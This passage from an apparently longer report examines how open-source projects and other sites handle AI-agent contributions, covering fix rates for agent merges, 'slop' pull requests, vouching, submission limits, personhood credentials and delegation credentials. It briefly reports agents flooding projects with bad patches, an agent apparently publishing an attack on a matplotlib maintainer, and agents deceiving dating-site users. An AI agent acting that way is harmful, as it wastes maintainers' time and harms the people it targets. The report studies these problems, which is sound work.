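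About 4.5% of the agents' merges needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. Within the same projects and period, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human merges, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. People opened 89% of the fixes to human work. Where the researchers could classify individual commits, agents made every commit in about three-quarters of the agents' fixes.

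These figures suggest that people often leave the repair to an agent as well, but they may still have been paying attention. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot. Somebody may have noticed the bug, worked out the cause and told Copilot to fix it. The data record who opened or marked a fix, not who asked for it. The data also cover only the first seven months of 2025, when agents were less capable and people may have supervised them differently.

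Other studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite have mixed findings. Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review on 61.4% of agents' pull requests, although a person can read a change without leaving a comment. Seo and colleagues found that programmers feel less ownership of code as the agent that writes it becomes more autonomous. But Sawada and colleagues tracked 508 files that agents had created and found that people made 83.2% of the commits to them. That count includes every kind of change, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked only at fixes, so both results can be true.

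A quick bug fix now gives maintainers weaker evidence that a contributor is conscientious, because an agent can return to fix its own bugs even when the person whose account it uses has forgotten the project.

### Consent and understanding

Manji's proposals would mainly help to prove consent. If approval requires a credential that only a person can use, it shows that this person accepted a specific version of the code at a particular time. A cryptographic signature on each action could give outsiders similar proof. Software can check such evidence automatically because consent can be a single act. Consent is also most of what an institution needs to hold someone responsible.

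A reviewer may only partly understand a change, and no single act proves that they understood it. Manji asked his two engineers to rate, out of five, whether they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests. One engineer, E1, answered three, and the other answered four. E1 also said that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". GitHub recorded those approvals the same way as those that had taken real thought.

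A person can also understand a change without consenting to what happens next. E1 understood two agent-built pull requests well enough to find a problem, and approved them on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded both as unconditional, and the pull requests were merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji now advises reviewers to put conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

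Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. E1 once ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had been "green by luck". A finding like that is good evidence that the change was seriously examined, but an agent could have run the same test. Someone has to question the person when no agent can help them answer to learn what they understand, as Undark's editors did when they got their would-be contributor on the phone. A project can easily require proof of consent for every pull request, but few volunteer maintainers have time to hold that conversation with every newcomer.

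## How well do vouching, track records and submission limits work?

Few volunteer projects have time to question every newcomer, so many use quicker checks. They can ask an established member to vouch for a newcomer, look for earlier accepted work, or limit the number of submissions from one account. A project can adopt any of these almost immediately, without asking for identity documents.

### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

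Maintainers often rename or tag pull requests they consider "slop", a common insult for careless AI-generated work. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) therefore searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop", "AI spam" or a similar term in the title or a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

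Until mid-2025, the monthly count never rose above five. It reached 50 in October 2025 and 342 in May 2026, then stayed above 320 for the remaining two months. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects contributed to the count, and two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python toolkit Click, supplied about 42% of the total. The true number of bad requests is certainly higher, since many maintainers close them without calling them slop. Part of the rise may only reflect more people using the word.

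Maintainers merged 11 of the requests, or 0.6%. In a study from before AI coding tools, projects merged nearly 85% of pull requests. This comparison is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they have decided to reject. The flagged requests looked ordinary. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, and two-thirds linked to a reported issue.

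About 14% of the requests disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These rates don't apply to everyone who codes with AI, since a contributor who discloses it and sends good work is unlikely to appear in the data. Some of the other senders may not have used AI, although only 4% protested.

The table gives the maintainers' main reasons for flagging or closing the requests. A request could have more than one.

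| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change had no apparent value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another open request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 |
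| The code might be malicious | 3 |

Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439 cases where maintainers gave no reason. In other projects, maintainers usually gave one, mostly about the work or the project's rules, so they had already spent time on the request. Vouching, track records and submission limits are meant to save that time by letting maintainers decide earlier, on less evidence.

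### Vouching for a GitHub account

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. In his announcement, posted as mitchellh, he wrote that AI had eliminated the natural barrier that let projects trust people by default. Vouch replaces that default with a list. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), describes roughly this procedure:

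1. When somebody opens a pull request or an issue, the software looks up the account in a text file, normally kept with the project's code.
2. If the account isn't on the list, the software can close the submission automatically.
3. A member of the project can add the account by writing "vouch" in a comment.
4. A member can also write "denounce", which puts the account on the list as blocked, with a reason if they want to give one.

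By default, only people who already help run the project can vouch or denounce. A later version lets a project name its vouchers in a second file, according to an update from mitchellh. Projects can also admit everyone except the people they have denounced. Hashimoto leaves these choices to each project. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes him as saying that he is "not the value police for the world".

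A vouch shows that a maintainer was willing to admit an account. How much more it proves depends on what the maintainer checked. A maintainer who has met the newcomer can confirm that a person exists and perhaps identify them. A friendly introduction is weaker evidence because an agent could have written it. Even a well-informed vouch can't guarantee that the same person will be using the account next month, or will read what it submits.

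Vouch avoids one weakness that Douceur described. In his model, false members who got in could vouch for any number of others. By default, an account approved through Vouch may contribute but may not vouch for others, so an account approved by mistake can't bring in more.

Sharing lists weakens this protection. A project can accept everyone another project has vouched for, so good contributors don't have to start again each time, but a false account then only has to deceive the least careful project in the group. In *Show HN*, the programmer rosslazer describes software that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and computes a score for each user, giving more weight to popular projects. The next step was to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. Maintainers who relied on the scores would be trusting the judgment of people they don't know about contributors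 they don't know.

Denouncing hurts honest people most. A maintainer in a bad mood could get a programmer with one account under her own name blocked from several projects. An operator of AI agents can abandon a denounced account and open another. A project that admits only accounts on its approved list would block the new account, but it would have blocked the old one too, without any denunciation.

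### Endorsements on arXiv and LinkedIn

The preprint site arXiv has long used a form of vouching, which it calls endorsement. Until January 2026, a first-time author could generally avoid it with an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. OpenReview's experience supports the change, since nearly all of its impostors had confirmed university addresses. According to *Math Endorsement*, an author in mathematics can still qualify automatically, but only with both an institutional address and a paper that a co-author has already submitted.

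A newcomer to arXiv sends a code to a possible endorser, who enters it on a form. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field that were submitted between three months and five years earlier. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but they don't have to check that it is correct. The newcomer doesn't need another endorsement for later papers in the same field. A lecturer who lets an agent write her papers could therefore get one honest endorsement from a colleague and then keep submitting, with only arXiv's moderators to stop her.

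On LinkedIn, colleagues can confirm a member's work history, according to SocialPilot's *New LinkedIn Features and Updates to Grow Your Brand in 2026*. This confirmation covers less than a vouch on GitHub but is probably more reliable, because a former colleague is well placed to know whether somebody held a job. It would make it harder to pass off an invented journalist as real, but it wouldn't prevent account rental, because the account holder's career is real.

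The three kinds of voucher have different amounts to lose. A maintainer who admits a troublemaker with Vouch does so in front of colleagues, and the same small team has to clean up afterwards. That gives the maintainer a good reason to be careful, but the reason disappears once other projects copy the list, because they suffer from a mistake they didn't make. An arXiv endorser risks less, because endorsements are private and moderators have to deal with the bad papers, though arXiv can suspend a person's right to endorse. A colleague who confirms a past job on LinkedIn would rarely see what a later client thinks of the work.

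Careful vouchers can also be wrong. An editor who knew Caroline Williams personally was at first fooled by emails from someone impersonating her. A voucher who relies on email may vouch for someone they know without realizing that an impostor is writing the messages.

### Gates that require earlier work

A project can judge newcomers by their past work rather than by who knows them. Godot Engine (2026), which makes free software for building video games, announced that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need explicit permission before submitting new features or major restructuring. They are supposed to start with bug fixes and documentation, learning the code while the maintainers get to know them.

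Small fixes are also the easiest work for agents to produce. Godot's rule would have slowed Kai Gritun, because it counts only pull requests that Godot has merged, and that account rarely sent a project more than one. But an operator could concentrate on a single project, as Jia Tan did when earning the trust of xz's maintainer through years of good work.

Some maintainers have started to refuse small fixes for this reason. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes an account that had been almost inactive since 2018 and then sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in the code's comments. Claude had made the fixes and was credited as co-author. The fixes were harmless and correct, but Neil closed all three pull requests without replying because he concluded that they served the contributor's profile rather than the project.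 Refusing such fixes is understandable, but a shy beginner who really did notice a spelling mistake then loses the easiest way to start contributing.

Archestra, an AI software startup, tried several versions of a track-record check. Iskhakov (2026) recounts in *Let's talk about AI slop* that the company had offered $900 for a new feature. Legitimate programmers began discussing it, but AI accounts then swelled the thread to 253 comments, some of them abusive. A request for another feature drew 27 pull requests, most from people who hadn't tried to test their code. One employee was spending half a day a week cleaning up.

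Archestra built a bot that scored contributors by their merged pull requests and a few other signals. The scores helped the team tell contributors apart but didn't stop the spam. A second bot, an AI filter, closed some legitimate requests. The company then used a GitHub setting that lets only earlier contributors take part. This shut out both spam accounts and programmers who wanted to help, since neither had contributed before. Archestra added a registration page where newcomers accept rules on responsible AI use and solve a CAPTCHA, after which its software gives them the status of earlier contributors.

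By that point the gate had little to do with anyone's record. Passing it shows only that a person or a program completed a form. That may be enough to stop careless mass posting, but it wouldn't stop an operator who took a minute to register. Iskhakov calls the measure "a nuclear option", and the myNetwork case illustrates its drawback. Under Archestra's rules, Sinan Can Demir, a stranger to the myNetwork project, couldn't have posted his warning without registering first. The agent's accounts would have had to register too, and it is unclear whether the requirement would have been more likely to deter Demir or the agent.

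Reviewers seem to put less weight on a newcomer's profile than these gates do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code. Respondents said that when newcomers submit AI-written changes, they cared more about what the person did during the review than about reputation alone. They looked for things like evidence of testing and sensible replies to feedback. Most said they would treat a suspicious request from a newcomer differently in some way, but they didn't favour closing it automatically. These are stated preferences, and overworked maintainers may behave differently in practice.

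AutoGPT, a project for building agents, makes contributors meet several requirements before a review begins. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the maintainer Nicholas Tindle describes a required form, automated tests that block a merge, and a legal agreement that contributors must sign in a web browser. The project closes pull requests that are still unsigned after a week. AutoGPT now rarely gets pull requests that don't work, but it gets many that work and don't fit its plans. Tindle regards the signature as a way to detect humans because agents are bad at that step today, but this is unreliable because agents are improving quickly.

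Agents fill in the form exactly as instructed, while people sometimes don't. "If you don't follow the template, I know you're probably a person," says Tindle, who is kinder to those contributors. Other projects hold a missing or incomplete template against the contributor. Raskin and colleagues found 79 flagged requests where a bot had cited a breach of the contribution rules, and this was the most common breach. If AutoGPT's experience is typical, such bots will increasingly catch people and let agents through.

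### Limits on open pull requests

In June, GitHub (2026) began letting projects limit how many pull requests a user can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to wait for a merge or close a request before opening another. The limit doesn't apply to people with write access or to contributors the maintainers have put on a bypass list, and drafts don't count towards it. Requests opened by an agent count towards the limit of the user it works for, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

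Small projects can also use GitHub's limit on open pull requests per user. GRASS, a free mapping program, turned it on in August. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told colleagues that the limit could be anything from 1 to 1,000. Exempting trusted people from the limit assumes that they control their accounts, so Choinière left the bypass list empty to give the project some protection if somebody hijacked a regular contributor's account.

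GitHub argues for limits because a contributor can open a pull request in seconds, but a person still needs about as long to review one as before. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and were merging more than 90 million a month by the time of GitHub's post. A limit makes contributors choose which changes they most want reviewed. Tindle said the limit had made AutoGPT's maintainers want to review again, and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, said it helped with enthusiastic users who sent many nearly identical requests. GitHub picked these testimonials to promote its own feature, and it hasn't published figures from before and after.

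The slop study suggests that limits would stop only a minority of bad requests. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account sent one. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per account would have stopped only 35 of the 291 flagged requests at Click, which came from 256 accounts, and 156 of the 454 at Transformers, which came from 298. GitHub's rule is much looser because it counts only open requests. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged requests within about six hours, and each closure let the sender open another.

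Submission limits therefore work well against an account like the one that sent 52 bad requests, the most in the study, but poorly against 256 accounts that send one or two each. They also depend on each person having only one account. Under a limit of three per account, someone with ten accounts can submit thirty requests, and GitHub does little to check that people follow its rule of one free account each.

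The limits also apply to each project separately, so a limit of two would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, whose requests were spread over many projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across projects. It plans to let contributors bypass a limit automatically if they have an earlier merged request in the project, an old enough account or membership of an organisation. This would save maintainers from keeping lists by hand, but it would reward the kind of record that Kai Gritun built.

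### What happens to honest newcomers?

A beginner with no merged work and no friends in the project fails most of these checks for the same reasons a new fake account does. GitHub (2026) warned of this in February when it announced its plans for such tools, saying that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors who act in good faith, and gave this as the reason for making them optional. arXiv has the same problem, since a graduate student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. In *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher complains that arXiv refused to accommodate a disability, replying that "we cannot make exceptions".

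Nobody seems to have measured how many newcomers these gates turn away. The nearest figure comes from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which used 2023 and 2024 activity in 294 widely used projects to forecast 2025 activity if earlier patterns had continued. People who contributed only once to a project had their pull requests merged 18% less often than forecast, at a rate of roughly two in five instead of one in two. For other contributors, the shortfall was about 3%.

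More junk submissions can't explain all of this. One-time contributors sent only about 6% more requests than forecast, so projects must have accepted roughly 13% fewer of their changes in absolute terms. Some honest beginners may have stopped trying, or maintainers may have become stricter or overwhelmed. The data can't separate these explanations, and they don't show which projects had gates. Measuring a gate's effect would require comparing similar projects with and without one and counting how many first-time contributors came back.

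Maintainers reply that they have to protect their time, and that an open queue doesn't help beginners if nobody can get through it. At Archestra, spam was burying real contributors' messages before the company introduced restrictions. The founder of tldraw, a drawing tool, describes AI-written pull requests that looked good and were formally correct, but the AI had taken a badly described problem at face value, so the mistakes in the description multiplied in the code. Somebody has to read the pull request to discover this. Tindle adds that a project that merges such code has to maintain it forever.

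Projects lose little code by shutting out occasional contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such people made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but 1.7% of the commits. But some occasional contributors become regular ones. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of the AI policies of 209 projects, describes how the maintainers of the programming language Zig see reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a future contributor. By that reasoning, time spent on a clumsy beginner can benefit the project later, while time spent on an agent's patch yields at most the patch. Seventeen of the 209 projects have different rules for new and regular contributors.

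Projects that stop making this investment save time at first but later run short of maintainers, which Afroz and colleagues call a rigidity trap. This shortage is also a security problem. In the xz case, Jia Tan got control of the project partly because its only maintainer had no other help.

Vouching is meant to let in newcomers whom somebody is willing to introduce, but it takes more effort than most projects seem ready to make. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would probably adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automated tests, 67% chose checking that contributors understand their own changes, and only 39% chose verified identity or endorsement by trusted members. Hashimoto himself now predicts that large projects will "close contributions completely", as quoted in Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering.

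## Can someone prove they are a real person, and what does that prove?

A project that judges newcomers by their friends and earlier work can't always tell a shy beginner from an operator with a hundred accounts. A personhood credential would let the beginner prove that she is one person with one account, without giving her name. An issuer checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, gives her a single digital credential, and plays no part when she uses it. *Personhood credentials* bases the idea on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. The issuer's check therefore has to depend at some point on the physical world.

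### Four ways to check that somebody is a person

DiResta, who was one of the paper's many authors, has since compared four kinds of evidence that an issuer can use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Whom it leaves out | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document with a live image | A legal person, whose document nobody has enrolled with before | People without papers, including many refugees | States, and companies that check documents |
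| Biometrics | A body that has not enrolled before | People whose eyes, hands or fingerprints a scanner can't read | Whoever runs the scanners and the register |
| Social connections | A person whom other members know | Newcomers, dissidents and isolated people | Members whose word counts, especially the first ones |
| Trusted device | An approved device that holds the credential | People who don't have such a device | Manufacturers, and employers or agencies that hand out devices |

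Some identity documents are harder to fake than others. The chip in a modern passport holds data that the issuing state has signed, so a generated picture of a passport won't pass a check of the chip. Holders of American identity cards often have to send a photograph or video, which AI can fake. About 850 million people have no official identity document at all. Documents are also imperfect evidence of uniqueness, since someone with two nationalities can have two passports. A private company that issues credentials on the strength of passports still depends on the state to establish who exists.

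Biometrics test uniqueness more directly. The issuer compares each newcomer's iris, palm or face with those of everyone already on the register, and doesn't need a name. But false matches become more likely as the register grows. If the scans of two different people match by accident once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a register of ten million has about a 1% chance of being told she has already enrolled. The issuer also has to trust the scanner, because someone who tampered with it might be able to enrol people who don't exist.

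Social connections are good evidence that a person exists but poor evidence that she has enrolled only once. BrightID, for example, analyses an anonymous map of who is connected to whom. Someone with separate circles of friends at work, at church and in another town might get a credential through each. One remedy is a "pseudonym party", where everyone who wants a credential turns up in person at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. This uses the physical contact that Douceur left out of his model, but it is hard to arrange for contributors scattered around the world.

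A trusted device proves the least about people. It can show that a credential came from genuine hardware, but one person can own ten phones, and software can operate a phone. Devices are more useful for protecting a credential that someone obtained another way, because a thief then needs the phone too.

### One secret and many pseudonyms

*Personhood credentials* sets two requirements for any such system. First, each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and must either make it expire or periodically check that the original holder still has it. Second, the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody must be able to use the credential to connect those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

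Suppose Paula Brandt, who sent the charting library a twelve-line patch, is a real person and wants a credential. Her phone creates a private key and a matching public key, as it would for digital signatures. The issuer examines her passport, finds that nobody has enrolled with it before, and lets her add one public key to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that someone has used this passport without recording which key she added. The private key stays on her phone and serves as her secret.

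When Paula joins a project, her phone computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(secret, service)

Here *service* is the project's name, and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length string of characters. The same secret and name always give the same string, so Paula's pseudonym at one project never changes. A different name gives a string with no visible relation to the first, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a string to the secret. Cryptographers call this string a nullifier. Electronic cash uses a similar method, in which a unique number exposes anyone who tries to spend the same coin twice.

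The project can't accept the string without proof, because Paula could have made it up. She can't prove it's genuine by revealing her secret, since anyone who had the secret could compute all her other pseudonyms. Instead, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a classic illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that he thinks are identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who sees the colours can always tell whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. The man ends up convinced the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

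Paula proves that she has a private key matching some public key on the issuer's list, and that H turns that private key and this project's name into the pseudonym she sent. The project learns that both statements are true, but not which key on the list is hers. Both statements have to be about the same private key, or she could prove that she has a valid credential and attach a new pseudonym each time.

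This hides her better when the list is longer. A list of a million keys hides her well, but if only the few hundred members of one community can get the credential, using it narrows the search to those people.

### What happens when a project bans her

Suppose Paula contributes to the charting library and to a weather program, and both projects ask for her credential. Real pseudonyms are much longer than the ones below.

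1. At the charting library, H(secret, "charts") gives 7F3A. The library stores this and accepts her.
2. At the weather program, H(secret, "weather") gives C918.
3. Paula lets an agent flood the charting library with bad patches, and the maintainers ban 7F3A.
4. She opens a new GitHub account with a new email address and tries again. Her secret and the library's name haven't changed, so her phone computes 7F3A and the library refuses her. If she sends a made-up pseudonym, the proof fails.
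5. The weather program still knows her as C918. If the two projects compared their records, they couldn't tell that 7F3A and C918 were the same person.

The ban still applies if Paula switches GitHub accounts, unlike a block on an account name. But the last step protects spammers as well as dissidents. Kai Gritun's public profile showed all 103 pull requests in one place, but with this system an operator could use a different GitHub account for every project and appear in each as a properly verified newcomer.

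GitHub could solve this by acting as the service itself. Everyone would then have one pseudonym for the whole site, and GitHub could enforce its rule of one free account per person. But GitHub could also connect everything a person does there. A mistaken ban would shut that person out of every project.

A determined person can still get back in. If the charting library accepts credentials from three issuers, Paula can enrol with all of them and appear as three people. *Personhood credentials* accepts this deliberately, because a single issuer would have too much power, and three accounts do far less damage than a hundred. Paula could also report her phone lost. If the issuer gives her a new secret, H produces a new pseudonym and she escapes the ban. An issuer that makes replacements hard to get also makes things harder for honest people who lose their phones. Expiry dates create the same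 problem, because renewing with a new secret would clear all her bans.

### World ID and Humanity Protocol

The best-known private system is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin. A device called the Orb photographs a person's iris and converts the image into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID. Worldcoin announced in July 2024 that it had 6 million sign-ups. Proof of Humanity, another system of this kind, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

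World recruited some of its early users, including people in developing countries, with a speculative cryptocurrency token. Critics asked whether those people understood what they were giving up and whether the payment was fair. Regulators in several countries have investigated how the company collects and stores biometric data, and some ordered it to stop. Authorities have since lifted some of the restrictions, and the company was still expanding World ID in April 2026.

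World has published the Orb's design, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, but this doesn't show that a particular Orb in a shopping centre matches the published design. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which developed World ID. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses Altman's two roles and states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

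Humanity Protocol had a more basic problem. According to DiResta, its founder admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had issued roughly nine million "Human IDs" but verified only about one million of them as human. Perhaps many people had started to enrol and never finished, but a website that accepted every Human ID as proof of a person would have been relying on an unverified ID in about eight cases out of nine. Cryptography can't correct this, because a zero-knowledge proof shows only that an ID is on the issuer's list, not how it got there.

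### First Person and the Linux kernel

First Person, the proposal most relevant to open-source maintainers, came out of the xz attack. In October 2024, Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, asked members of its decentralised trust group for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the resulting proposal and the system it would replace.

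Linux kernel developers already vouch for each other's keys. To join their "web of trust", a developer needs two others to sign her key, and one administrator maintains the keys by hand. This is manageable for the kernel but would be hard to repeat for tens of thousands of other projects. The system also works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, and some developers have reasons to keep their contacts private.

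First Person would combine two kinds of credentials. A community, such as a software project, would issue membership credentials, which count as personhood credentials only if the community gives each person no more than one. Members would also give each other relationship credentials, which are signed statements that two people know each other. Unlike a signature on a key, a relationship credential can stay private until its holder needs it. A developer could use her membership of one project to introduce herself to another.

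*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives this combination a mathematical basis. It defines how an ideal system would behave, including how it would prevent Sybil attacks and keep a person's activities separate, and then constructs protocols that achieve this. "Trusted authorities" issue the personhood credentials, so the guarantees still depend on those authorities being careful about whom they enrol.

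First Person might not have stopped Jia Tan. If one party ran all the accounts that pressed Collin to accept help, it would have needed several credentials, which might have made the pressure harder to stage. But Jia Tan's relationship with Collin was real enough that Collin could have honestly signed a relationship credential. If a government was behind the attack, as the Linux Foundation suspects, it could also have issued real documents for an invented person. Glenn Gore, the chief executive of Affinidi, a company that builds the software, makes only a modest claim for it in Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*: "it just raises the cost".

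Its promoters have disagreed about how far along it is. LF Decentralized Trust's *The First Person Linux Kernel Maintainer Verification Project* (2026), written for a session in February 2026, described the credentials as "being implemented" for the kernel, while Affinidi wrote that the kernel version was "still being explored". In a trial that week with 200 people at a conference, LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 new connections between people, and Affinidi counted 251. Neither number is evidence of security, since nobody there had much reason to cheat. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which helped draft the specification for relationship credentials, reports that kernel maintainers at a workshop saw promise in the approach.

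First Person's developers aimed to have a version ready for maintainers to review in Prague on 8 October 2026. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) announced a demonstration for 7 October, which they said would show that the kernel project could adopt the system. Reed, Montgomery and Gore (2026) announced another for 9 October, for open-source maintainers in general. In late 2026, then, First Person had working software, but *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* still described it as a proposal, and the kernel was still using its old web of trust.

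### Would people rent out their credentials?

*Personhood credentials* predicts that some people will sell their credentials. It argues that limiting each person to one makes credentials expensive to buy, because fewer are for sale and sellers lose access to the services that require one.

That argument is reasonable for selling a credential outright but weaker for renting one out, because the consequences of misuse under one pseudonym don't carry over to the others. Somebody who never writes code loses nothing if GitHub bans her pseudonym there, and she can still use her credential at her bank. The freelancers who rented out their accounts to North Korean workers would probably accept a similar deal and turn up for any periodic check.

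The limit does make large operations harder. Someone who wants a thousand accounts at a service that accepts one issuer has to find and pay a thousand people and hope they all keep quiet. This would seriously hinder anyone trying to swing a poll or flood a project from hundreds of accounts. It would matter much less to an attacker who, like Jia Tan, needs only one trusted account.

### Privacy and growing compulsion

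The cryptography keeps a credential from linking someone's accounts, but websites can still recognise people by other means, such as their browser characteristics. A dishonest site could also ask users to upload a passport to "renew" their credentials, and some would surely comply. Most people cannot check the mathematics themselves, so fear of surveillance may discourage them from speaking freely even if the system works as designed.

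DiResta also worries that a voluntary credential will gradually become compulsory. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep records of pension payments, and the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. Federal agencies had to use the numbers in new identification systems from 1943, the tax authority adopted them in 1962, and banks had to collect them from 1970. These steps, each taken for its own reasons, together produced something close to a national identity number.

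People can come under pressure to verify their AI agents even if no law requires it. *Personhood credentials* points out that if trustworthy people can easily verify their agents, others will start to distrust unverified ones. The paper counts this as an advantage because it gives people a reason to verify voluntarily. But the same pressure would fall on contributors who refuse a credential on principle, and the paper acknowledges that others may discount what they write.

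Supporters reply that if websites can't tell people from agents, they may demand passports from everyone, which would be worse than asking for a credential that hides the holder's name. Courts can also limit what identification companies demand. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. DiResta would require strong proof in areas such as banking and health, only proof of personhood in others, and no proof on much of the internet.

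Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In a November 2025 survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. DiResta doesn't give a figure for contributing to software projects or journals. GitHub is partly a workplace and partly a social network, so either figure could be closer for software projects. Most respondents had also probably never used such credentials, and finding them convenient or inconvenient might change their minds.

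### Who controls the issuers?

An issuer decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could keep credentials from its critics or, if a system depends on special scanners, keep the scanners out of the country. An issuer could also cheat by giving itself thousands of credentials for people who don't exist. Services would find this hard to detect, because the privacy protections that hide Paula would hide the invented people too.

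The usual answer is to have several issuers and outside audits. Someone who distrusts one issuer can then use another, and a service can stop accepting an issuer that cheats. But each additional issuer gives a dishonest person a chance to get another account. Two issuers that rely on the same identity card could prevent this by checking whether someone had already used the card with the other. That check would also link the two issuers, and some people use separate issuers to avoid such a link.

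Competition may not last, either. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few companies control access to payments and work. Services will probably prefer issuers whose credentials most of their users already hold, and users will prefer issuers that most services accept, so a small lead could grow quickly. Audits would still be useful in such a market, but someone with a complaint about an issuer would have no real alternative.

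### People whom the scanners fail

Some people have no eyes or hands to scan. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, and faces change with age. In India, failed Aadhaar checks have reportedly kept people from food rations and welfare payments they were entitled to, so even a low error rate can leave someone without food. People also can't replace their fingerprints if someone steals the data.

DiResta's remedy is to offer more than one way to qualify, with a simple procedure for appeals and lost credentials. This is clearly right for welfare payments, where wrongly refusing somebody does serious harm. But it weakens the limit of one credential per person, because somebody who enrolled with her iris might enrol again through the route for people who can't be scanned. An issuer could reduce this risk by having staff examine those cases, but the people who already have the most trouble enrolling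 would then wait the longest.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Even if every credential belonged to one living person who never lent it to anyone, that person could still give the account to an agent after signing up. *Personhood credentials* uses the example of a dating site, where someone might hand a verified profile to an agent and have it deceive the people who reply. The site could ban agents from verified accounts, but it would have to detect them by their behaviour, because the credential would still be valid.

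An injured party also can't do much with a pseudonym. Suing someone requires knowing who they are, and the paper acknowledges that a personhood credential alone doesn't reveal this. A service can exclude the holder, but that is a real penalty only for people who value their place there.

The operator of MJ Rathbun could have obtained a personhood credential honestly and connected it to the agent's account. matplotlib could then have banned the operator and blocked any new account opened with the same credential. But Shambaugh already assumed that somebody had deployed the agent. The credential would have confirmed that this person existed, but not whether they wrote the attack on him, read it before it appeared, or would ever take responsibility for it.

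## Can an agent carry proof of whom it acts for?

A personhood credential can show a maintainer that a person is behind an account, but it contains nothing about any agent using the account. A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named agent may do certain things for a particular person until a set date. The agent presents this credential with its work.

People already delegate to ordinary software in a similar way. Someone who wants a calendar app to show her flights logs in to the airline and allows the app to read her bookings, without giving it her password. She can withdraw that permission later. A standard called OAuth handles this exchange on much of the web. Most proposals for agents extend or borrow from OAuth, although an agent that writes and submits code can do far more than a calendar app.

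### From the operator to the submission

The designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. A service checks who the operator is. That may mean a passport, a company login or only an email address.
2. Software creates a private and a public key for the agent. These are separate from the operator's own keys, so a recipient can tell the agent's signatures from hers.
3. The operator signs a delegation credential with her own key. It contains the agent's public key, the actions she permits (the scope) and an expiry date.
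4. The agent, or a program that holds its key, signs each submission and attaches the credential.
5. The recipient checks the agent's signature, then the operator's signature on the credential, then the evidence that connects the operator's key to a person. It also checks that the submission is within the scope, that the credential hasn't expired and that the operator hasn't revoked it.

Revocation is the only one of these checks that needs current information from an outside source. A signature stays mathematically valid even after the credential is cancelled, so the recipient has to check with a service that tracks cancellations. A short expiry period limits the damage if that service is slow or unreachable.

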